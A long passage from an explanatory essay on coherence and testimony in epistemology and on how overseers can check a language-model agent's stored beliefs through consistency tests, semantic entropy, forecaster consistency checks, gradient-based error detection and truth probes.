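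A second witness who copied the first adds no evidence, like the junior clerk who copied the senior clerk's sheet. Even a small risk of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copied the first, and the two otherwise reported independently, two reports against Smith give a probability of only 0.16, instead of 0.55. A 1% chance of copying reduces it to 0.39. The 10% risk matters so much because independent witnesses this unreliable would agree less than 2% of the time, so about 86% of matches would be copies. Olsson is still right that a slight influence doesn't entirely cancel the effect of agreement.

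The calculation also assumes that mistaken witnesses spread their accusations evenly. Suppose Smith has a criminal record, and mistaken witnesses name him one time in ten when he is innocent. The likelihood ratio of a report against him falls from 11 to 1.1, and two matching reports raise the probability only from 0.010 to 0.012. Contract dates have a similar problem. An agent that guesses an end date is more likely to pick the last day of a month than a day at random, so two notes that give "30 June" are weaker evidence than two that give "17 June".

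### Replies on BonJour's behalf

The dispute may partly be about what it means for a witness to have no credibility. Roche thinks BonJour meant that a claim has a probability of 0.5 after the witness reports it. With 100 suspects, such a witness is very good, since one report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.01 to 0.50 and a second raises it to 0.99. Even BonJour's remark about liars is defensible on this reading, if a habitual liar is right 10% of the time and tells lies that vary at random. Lewis and BonJour could then both be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that 0.5 is an unusual definition of having no credibility.

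According to *Against Coherence*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Olsson, conceding that beliefs about the world need some credibility of their own gives up a central motive for coherentism and leads to what BonJour called weak foundationalism. Roche replies that credibility is not the same as justification. BonJour had imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Norman's belief that the president is in New York is good evidence for anyone who knows about his gift, but a coherentist can still deny that Norman himself is justified in believing it.

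Likewise, an overseer who has audited an agent's notes knows how credible they are, even if the agent has no evidence about it.

Huemer himself later rejected his own refutation of coherentism. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can raise the probability of what they report. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, his summary of a 2011 paper, again defends the theory against the proof. He replaces both of the proof's conditions:

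- For independence, he requires only that after the first report, the second is more likely if A is true than if A is false: P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A).
- For a lack of credibility, he requires only that a report has no effect if the other witness fails to confirm it: P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A).

Agreement can raise the probability of A when both of these conditions hold, but so can a single report. Suppose A has a starting probability of 0.5, and two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about whether A is true. If the first says yes, the probability rises to 0.6. If the second also says yes, it rises to 0.69, and if the second says no, it returns to 0.5, as Huemer's second condition requires. Because the first answer raised the probability on its own, most people would say that the first witness had some credibility to begin with.

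Poston defends BonJour with a story. One night he saw an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom and thought nothing of it. The next day the boy said something like "snake", and a few days later his six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark would have meant much alone. After the second remark, Poston began to take the idea seriously. He moved all the furniture out of the room and found a snake. He argues that noticing the coherence changed how much each piece of evidence counted. The proof shows that the separate reports must count for something if their agreement does, but not that they must have counted before anyone noticed the agreement.

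Critics answer that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more suspicious each time. Poston accepts that a person might reason like that, but denies that they must. He compares this to someone who assumes a coin is fair and then gets 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. If they were completely certain at the start, ordinary updating could never change their mind, so they have to go back and revise the assumption. People often do think this way, but the example is also a good argument against being completely certain. Someone who had allowed even a one-in-a-million chance that the coin was strongly biased towards heads would have detected the bias by ordinary updating. An overseer can likewise give an unproven memory a small chance of being reliable instead of none.

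A more radical reply is to stop using probabilities. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is a way to decide which claims in a set to accept. Two claims cohere if one explains the other or if they jointly explain something else, and they conflict if they contradict each other. A person should respect as many of these relations as possible, by accepting both or rejecting both of two claims that cohere, and accepting one and rejecting the other when two claims conflict. In another paper from 2021, Poston argued that BonJour's view fails only within the probabilistic framework and not within Thagard's.

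Even so, coherence alone doesn't make beliefs credible in Thagard's theory. If the agent's notes all cohere, rejecting all of them satisfies the coherence relations just as well as accepting all of them. Thagard breaks this tie by giving observation reports some acceptability of their own, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia counts his theory as a form of weak foundationalism.

### Measuring coherence

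A checker that scores how well beliefs fit together, and trusts sets with higher scores, needs a definition of fit. Lewis called a set congruent if each member becomes more probable when we assume the rest. Olsson describes a congruent set that is still plainly incoherent. Suppose that in some town only students like parties, and all of them do, while only people in their eighties watch birds, and all of them do. A few people in their eighties are students. Four reports describe a suspect as a student, a lover of parties, a person in their eighties and a birdwatcher. The set is congruent because each report is supported by another, but it combines two descriptions that rarely fit the same person. An agent's memory could contain two such clusters, one based on a contract's original terms and the other on an amendment.

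Two later measures give degrees of coherence. The overlap measure divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It runs from 0, if the claims exclude each other, to 1, if they come to the same thing. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that both are true by what it would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

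Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Unrelated claims score 1, and the measure has no upper limit. The table applies both to the 100 suspects.

| Reports | Probability that all are true, before anyone testifies | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith", from two witnesses | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| "Smith", from three witnesses | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| "Smith, Jones or Brown", from two witnesses | 0.03 | 1 | 33 |
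| "Smith or Jones" and "Smith or Brown" | 0.01 | 0.33 | 25 |

Olsson suggests that the overlap measure captures how far reports agree, and that Shogenji's measure captures how striking their agreement is. Philosophers have proposed many other measures without settling on one. All the scores in the table depend only on what the witnesses claim, so they would be the same whether the witnesses are right half the time or pick names at random.

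A set of beliefs can also become more coherent when it grows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. Their reports fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a case of this kind in 1994 to argue that coherence is no sign of truth, because three claims are less likely to be true together than two of them. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores the new evidence from Rick's report, which can make the larger set more probable than the smaller one was before. Their reply works only if the third claim comes from a witness like Rick. If an agent finds two notes that clash and makes up a third to reconcile them, its memory becomes more coherent without gaining any evidence.

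### The impossibility results

Two theorems show that no such measure can be a fully reliable guide to truth. Call a measure truth-conducive if, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is always more likely to be true. Both theorems assume conditions that favour coherence:

- The reports are independent, and each has some credibility.
- The witnesses in the two sets are equally reliable.
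- The degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first theorem in 2003. They found two sets of three claims where one set is more probable if the witnesses' reliability is low, and the other is more probable if it is high. A measure has to rank the two sets without taking reliability into account, so any ranking will be wrong at some level of reliability.

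Olsson's theorem of 2005 uses two witnesses who make the same claim, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose that either both witnesses saw the crime and always name the culprit, or neither saw it and both name suspects at random. Let r be the starting probability that they saw it, and p the starting probability that the person they name is guilty. If they agree, Poston's account of the model gives:

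P(guilty | both reports) = (r + p²(1 − r)) / (r + p(1 − r))

The table compares a crime with 100 suspects, where agreement scores 100 on Shogenji's measure, and a crime with two suspects, where it scores 2.

| Starting probability that the witnesses saw the crime | Probability of guilt with 100 suspects | Probability of guilt with 2 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

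If the witnesses may well have seen the crime, their agreement on one name out of a hundred is strong evidence that they did. If they were almost certainly guessing, their reports matter less, and the claim that was more probable at the start is still more probable. Olsson proved that a case like the second row exists for every measure that scores agreement on more probable claims differently from agreement on less probable ones.

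This particular proof doesn't apply to the overlap measure, because that measure scores every case of complete agreement as 1. But it neglects how many people agree. Olsson compares two people who both report that a die landed on one with a group of 100 people, 99 of whom report a one while the other reports "one or two". The overlap measure rates the larger group as less coherent, though its reports are obviously more convincing.

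The theorems differ in what they hold equal. Bovens and Hartmann fix both the reliability of the witnesses and the starting probability that all the claims are true. Olsson fixes only the starting probability that the witnesses are reliable. Some philosophers want to hold more things equal, to make it easier to show that coherence leads to truth, but with enough restrictions coherence would lead to truth by definition.

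In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set of beliefs was usually, though not always, the more probable one. So coherence has some value as a rough guide, provided the checker also estimates how reliable and independent the sources are. Incoherence can also reveal an error, since two different end dates for one contract can't both be right.

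### Whether Lewis rescued memory

Lewis defended memory by arguing that we know memories have some credibility, though not how much, and that their agreement can raise their probability enough for us to rely on them. But Olsson points out that the final probability depends on the memories' initial credibility as well as their agreement. Two witnesses who are right 10% of the time bring the probability of Smith's guilt to 0.55 by agreeing, while two who are right 2% of the time bring it to 0.04. This leaves a gap in Lewis's defence, because someone who knows only that the witnesses are better than chance can't tell which of these cases they are in.

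Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, conclude that Lewis was essentially right about the need for individual credibility. His more hopeful claim, that agreement can make memories probable enough to rely on, depends on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any possibility treats them all as equally probable. In the table above, a person who knows nothing about two witnesses, and so gives them an even chance of having seen the crime, reaches a probability of 0.99 when they agree. But if the same person distinguished several ways of being unreliable and treated each as just as probable as being reliable, the witnesses would start with a lower chance of being reliable.

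An agent's overseer may not need the principle, because they can compare some notes with surviving originals and start from a measured accuracy rate. Links between notes then help show which ones can count as independent evidence.

### John Dean and the White House tapes

Long, coherent memories can rarely be checked against a recording of the events. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) examines a case where this was possible. Dean had been counsel to President Richard Nixon. In June 1973 he testified to the Senate committee investigating the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices and the White House's efforts to cover up its involvement. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". He had no diary, but had gone through newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he was doing at the time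 of each story. Soon after he testified, the committee learned that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in his office. Neisser compared the published transcripts of two meetings with Dean's account of them.

The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury charged only seven people over the break-in. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him informed, and praised Dean's work. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things, and that he warned Nixon the matter might one day unravel. Neisser found that "hardly a word" of this was true. None of these remarks is in the opening part of the transcript, and later in the meeting Dean predicted the opposite, that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon did eventually praise him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean didn't mention this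 striking phrase.

Cross-examination did little to expose the errors. Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words. Dean evaded the question several times, then claimed to remember some of them closely. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall. Dean's answers matched his written statement well, but he referred to that statement before giving them, and Neisser suspects that he was remembering it instead of the meeting. If so, the match added no evidence that the statement was true.

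Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better, at least the first hour, when he was alone with Nixon. He had prepared a report for it, including a warning about a cancer on the presidency, and he recalled its substance correctly. He also remembered Nixon saying that a million dollars to pay off the burglars would be no problem. Nixon said this repeatedly on 21 March, but Dean placed the remark in a meeting on 13 March, and the transcript of that meeting doesn't contain it. Dean said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning towards Haldeman to say it.

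Dean was right on the larger questions. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the senior officials Dean had accused went to prison. Neisser argues that Dean remembered what many conversations had in common and described it as if it had happened in one. He calls such memories "repisodic" because they seem to be of a single episode but represent something that happened repeatedly.

The study covers one man and two conversations, and Neisser guesses that Dean's ambition and the importance of the occasion made his memory unusually inventive. It still shows that a coherent account can be accurate on some points and wrong on others. Dean had observed Nixon's attitude at many meetings, so he had many chances to get it right, but he had heard the opening words of the 15 September meeting only once. An agent may likewise have read a contract's end date only once, even if its notes about the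 supplier are detailed and consistent.

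## Consistency tests on a single model

An overseer can test a language model's consistency without an answer key by repeating a question, rewording it, asking about its opposite, or asking related questions whose answers should fit together. The overseer can ask each question in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. This avoids the problem with John Dean's answers, which were bound to match his written statement because he referred to it before answering questions about it.

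Repeating a question is more useful for testing beliefs in a model's weights, such as public facts about the supplier, than for testing written notes. If an agent's memory file is in its context window and says the contract ends on 30 June, the model will probably give that date every time, which adds no evidence that the date is correct. Related questions work better for written notes because the answers may come from different notes. If the agent gives 30 June as the end of the contract and 15 July as the last day for cancelling it, at least one of those dates is wrong.

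### Repeating the question

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that uses this variation to find false statements. The method compares an answer with several new answers to the same question and treats a claim as suspect if they don't support it. The test used 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

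*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a related measure, semantic entropy, which depends on how widely the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. A simple version for the question "In which city does the supplier have its head office?" works as follows:

1. Ask the model ten times.
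2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Rotterdam" and "It's in Rotterdam" belong together. Suppose this gives seven answers for Rotterdam, two for Antwerp and one for Hamburg.
3. Turn the counts into proportions pᵢ and calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
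|---|---|
| Ten for Rotterdam | 0 |
| Five for Rotterdam, five for Antwerp | 0.69 |
| Seven for Rotterdam, two for Antwerp, one for Hamburg | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all meant Rotterdam would score 2.30. Oddly, an even split between two cities scores lower than seven answers for Rotterdam and three for other places, even though its most common answer has less support. Ten answers for Antwerp would also score 0, whether or not the supplier is there.

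The grouping can also be wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

Tests like this are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for a method based on the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, where a model gives different wrong answers when asked the same question again. They state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because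 it learned a common misconception from its training data.

### Testing related answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried four other tests on forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Nobody knew the right answers, because the events lay in the future, but the answers still had to obey certain rules:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
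- **Rephrasing:** rewording a question must not change the answer.
- **Change over time:** some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record can't get slower.
- **Bayes' rule:** P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A).

| Test | Sample | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs of questions | 52.6% | 10.9% |
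| Rephrasing | 104 questions, each with three rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 50 questions, each about five years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A strong violation scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is not comparable with the others because its score is the square root of the mismatch, so any mismatch above 0.04 counts as strong. The researchers also repeated questions word for word and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rephrasing test.

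A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If an agent gives a probability of 70% that the contract will still be in force in August and 80% that it will have ended by then, the overseer knows that at least one of these is wrong but still doesn't know when the contract ends. This inference holds only if the questions are related in the way the overseer thinks. A reworded question may have a slightly different meaning, and Fluri and colleagues admit that they may have missed some cases of this despite checking by hand.

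Passing the tests proves much less, because a model can pass by applying a simple rule that is wrong. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on a few facts about each. It was inconsistent in only 78 cases (5%), refusing bail and then granting it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was more consistent here because a simple rule can easily handle a few facts, and they note that its decisions weren't necessarily legally correct.

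A source can contradict itself occasionally and still be good overall. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, yet its assessment of a position sometimes changed when researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which made no difference to the game in the positions tested. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the assessment changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions.

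### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

If consistent models also tend to be accurate, an overseer could use consistency to choose between models before knowing the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, investigated this with ten tests and a common unit for measuring violations. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The researchers measured inconsistency by the profit that such a bettor could guarantee. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

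−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Probabilities of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its negation give a profit of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both pairs add up to 0.10 away from 1, but the second is a worse contradiction because its two answers put the chance that the event won't happen at 11% and 1%.

The researchers tested forecasters based on eight models on questions about events that had since been settled. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, a measure of how far its probabilities were from what happened. A correlation near 1 in the table means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

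| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rephrasing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional test requires that P(A) × P(B | A) equal P(A and B). It may work better than the others because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rephrasing tests but fails this one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The combined tests did only a little better than the exam scores. With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from comparing a small number of whole forecasters, so they don't directly show whether to believe a particular answer.

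Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate in an experiment by Paleka and colleagues. Their forecaster put related questions to GPT-4o mini and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with each other. This improved consistency on the tests used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other tests. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rephrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several ways to train models to be more coherent. After such training, an overseer should probably treat consistency as weaker evidence of accuracy, because the developer has selected for it directly.

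Later models do well on the easiest tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most were highly consistent on questions such as whether bitcoin was at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000. On harder tests, the result can depend on how the overseer obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's first output token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. A system built from several models can also break rules that each model obeys on its own. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) about World Health Organization emergency declarations, different models' probabilities for the three possible outcomes added up to only 0.71.

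If a test required perfect consistency, models would fail it in almost every case. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model satisfied all four constraints to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject. An overseer therefore has to decide how large a violation must be to matter.

### How well these tests detect errors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every method. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The resampling methods could use five extra answers. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives AUROC scores for two of the models.

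| Method | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 14B | Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.664 | 0.589 |
| SelfCheckGPT, looking for contradictions | 0.737 | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.509 | 0.616 |
| Probability of the words in one answer | 0.760 | 0.672 | 0.783 | 0.776 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.772 |

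With Qwen3 14B, SelfCheckGPT rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 63% of the time, and semantic entropy did so only 59% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues reported 79% for semantic entropy, but the two studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

The probability that a model gave to the words of a single answer was often as informative as several new answers, and it takes much less computation to obtain. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Memories* that resampling often takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as answering once. They made resampling up to three times faster by reusing the computation for openings that several answers share, such as "The capital of Brazil is". However, an overseer needs access to the word probabilities to use the single-answer method, and not every supplier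 provides them. The trained probe did best in three of the four columns, but training it required labelled answers.

The models in these tests were small by late-2026 standards, and the rankings varied by model and task. Before relying on a test, an overseer would need to measure its performance on the model in question, which requires at least some questions with known answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

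A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time it is asked. Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that detection methods based on uncertainty often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. A stable answer is therefore stronger evidence when fewer of the model's errors are stable. Suppose 90% of a model's right answers are stable. If only 5% of its wrong answers are stable, a stable answer has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.70 to 0.98. If 40% of its wrong answers are stable, the ratio is 2.25 and the probability rises only to 0.84. Asking the question more times would not help separate stable errors from correct answers.

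Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these errors stubborn and look for them inside the model. Their idea is that a model learns a real fact from many different contexts, so many of its weights support it, whereas a stubborn error comes from a few noisy examples and is more fragile. Their method tests for fragility in four steps:

1. Ask a question such as "Who directed Inception?" and pick out the name in the answer.
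2. Calculate the gradient for that name, which shows how small changes to the weights in the model's last block would affect the probability of the name.
3. Add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, and calculate the gradient again.
4. Multiply the size of the first gradient by a measure of how far the two gradients differ in direction:

score = size of first gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients)

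A high score suggests an error. To test this, the researchers asked each question five times and kept only those that a model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. They compared their method with six existing ones on trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and real Google searches. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Best of the six existing methods | Gradient sensitivity |
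|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trivia | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, searches | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, searches | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Gradient sensitivity scored highest every time, but by a large margin only on the Wikipedia questions. The answers can't have been completely stable, because semantic entropy would then have been zero for every question and its AUROC would have been 0.5. The test therefore covers errors that a model usually repeats, and may be less informative about those it always repeats. The researchers judged correctness by each answer's similarity to a reference answer, which is a rough guide.

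The method requires computing gradients, so an overseer with black-box access can't use it. It also depends on finding a name or similar item in the answer. Most importantly for stored beliefs, Liew and colleagues expect it to flag some rare facts as errors, because a model may memorise a rare truth from a few examples in much the same way as a falsehood. They consider this caution desirable where mistakes have serious consequences. But the beliefs an overseer most needs to check are often rare facts, since common ones are easy to look up.

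### Coherent explanations

Overseers can also ask a model to explain a belief and check whether the explanation makes sense. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that this can mislead, because explanations may become more coherent as they become less grounded in the facts. In the experiments, a model (mainly Claude Opus 4.5) repeatedly looked at measurements, explained what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result. The action counted as successful if performance improved, and the explanation did if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

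| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Making ten benchmark programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Improving the training of one small neural network | 60% | 90% |

The processor's counters gave only indirect signs of why a program was slow, while the neural network's measurements showed fairly directly what was going wrong. In one case, the model proposed speeding up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but its remedy increased the network's error.

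These results suggest that similarly well-organised explanations can be right 41% of the time in one task and 90% in another, so their form is a poor guide to their accuracy. They don't support the claim that coherence increases as contact with the facts weakens, because Chacón Sartori never measured coherence and instead treated it as constant, on the grounds that the required format made the model set out its reasoning consistently every time. The two tasks also differed in difficulty, in the number of available actions and in how much the model had probably read about them. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this, and claims only that such a reversal can happen, not that poor measurements caused it.

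An agent that had only guessed "30 June" could still explain the date coherently, for instance by saying that the contract ends with the company's financial year.

### Adopting claims because they fit

Consistency among an agent's beliefs is weaker evidence that they are true if the agent accepted them because they were consistent. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, studied how language models decide whether to accept a claim. They gave a model a forecast, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and had it answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They measured the probability of each answer from the model's output and found how many accepting peers it took to bring the probability of ADOPT to 50%.

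Mistral 7B needed 2.1 peers to accept a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The fractions come from interpolation. The other model, Qwen2.5 3B, needed 3 peers to accept a plausible forecast if they were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Prior belief also mattered, as Qwen needed considerably more peers to accept that tomorrow would be 22°C when the prompt told it to expect a heat wave or a cold snap. The researchers found the same general pattern with forecasts of commuting times.

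Part of this pattern comes from the instructions. In the standard set-up, the prompt told the model that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, "unless it is clearly false". An agent described as hardened ignored its peers completely, while one described as credulous followed a single peer. The experiments used only two small models, and forecasts that neither model could check, so they don't show how often agents accept falsehoods.

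Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated groups of 30 agents that influenced each other. They added agents that never gave up a claim until the whole group accepted it, and then removed that pressure. The group went on believing the claim, even when it was implausible, so its continued agreement did not show that anyone still had a reason for the belief.

If an agent stores only claims that fit its existing beliefs, repeating that check later gives no further evidence that the stored claims are true. Suppose 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones fit what the agent already believes. The first check then has a likelihood ratio of 3, but every stored claim will pass the same check again, whether true or false, so the second check has a ratio of 1. For example, an agent that believes a contract ends on 30 June might reject an email giving 30 September, and its memory would still look consistent.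 An overseer could discover the rejection only from a record of rejected claims.

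## Reading what a model takes to be true

Besides comparing a model's answers with each other, an overseer can check a claim, such as "The supplier has its head office in Rotterdam", against what the model learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) calls this fact-checking without retrieval. The claim can come from a person, a memory file or another model. The checker receives only the claim's text, with no documents or search results, and produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is true.

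Such a check is a coherence check, because it compares a claim with what the model absorbed in training. The score depends only on the claim's wording and the model's weights. If the supplier moved to Antwerp after training ended, the claim about Rotterdam would keep the same score. A false claim could also score well if most of the training texts made the same mistake. The score can still give evidence about the world, because people who had observed the world wrote many of those texts, but only on subjects the texts covered. They did not cover a private contract, so a score for "The contract ends on 30 June" might reflect little more than how typical the date sounds.

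### How a truth probe works

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the claim is true. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in the claim. SAPLMA, the trained probe that did well in the comparison by Li and colleagues, uses the activations from a single layer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues built a probe called INTRA that combines all the tokens in a claim and about a third of the model's layers:

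1. In each layer, take a weighted average of the tokens' numbers. If hᵢ stands for the numbers of token i, its weight is exp(θ · hᵢ), divided by the total of this quantity over all the tokens. Training sets θ, which determines which tokens count most.
2. Turn each layer's average h into a probability that the claim is true, σ(W · h). Training sets W, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
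3. Put the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, since some layers tend to give higher values than others.
4. Add them up, with a weight for each layer fitted on a separate part of the training data:

score = Σ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

Here pₗ is the probability from layer l, q is the rescaling, βₗ is the layer's weight and b is a constant. On Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA used layers 11 to 22 and had an average AUROC of 0.777 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average was 0.744 with layer 16 alone, 0.653 with only the first few layers and 0.680 with only the last few.

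### Rare facts and disputed claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). They trained INTRA and most of the other probes on labelled claims from PopQA, a set of simple facts about famous and obscure subjects. The PopQA test claims had different subjects and question templates from the training claims. For a retrieval baseline, the researchers gave the same models five snippets from a web search before asking for a verdict. The table shows AUROC scores.

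| Claims | Asking the model | INTRA | Asking with search snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, including rare facts (Llama) | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.728 |
| Wild Hallucinations, on subjects outside Wikipedia (Llama) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.710 |
| Which country a city is in (Llama) | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| AVeriTeC, claims that professional fact-checkers investigated (Llama) | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| X-Fact, fact-checked claims in 25 languages (Llama) | 0.519 | 0.571 | 0.733 |
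| Average of all nine datasets (Llama) | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Average of all nine datasets (three models) | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.775 |

INTRA matched the retrieval baseline only with Llama. Its large lead on PopQA is partly due to training on the same kind of claim. Wild Hallucinations is a fairer test of rare facts, and INTRA did only slightly better than the baseline on it and no better than asking the model. Llama also generated the claims in both datasets, so the scores may not hold for rare claims from other sources. On claims that people had found worth investigating, even five snippets helped considerably.

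INTRA's advantage is speed, at about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.95 for the version with search. A larger model also stores more knowledge. GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, averaged 0.840 without search, higher than the small models did with search.

An AUROC can be converted into a rough likelihood ratio. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, INTRA's average of 0.733 corresponds to a check that passes 67% of true claims and 33% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 2, which would raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.70 to 0.83.

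### What a web search adds

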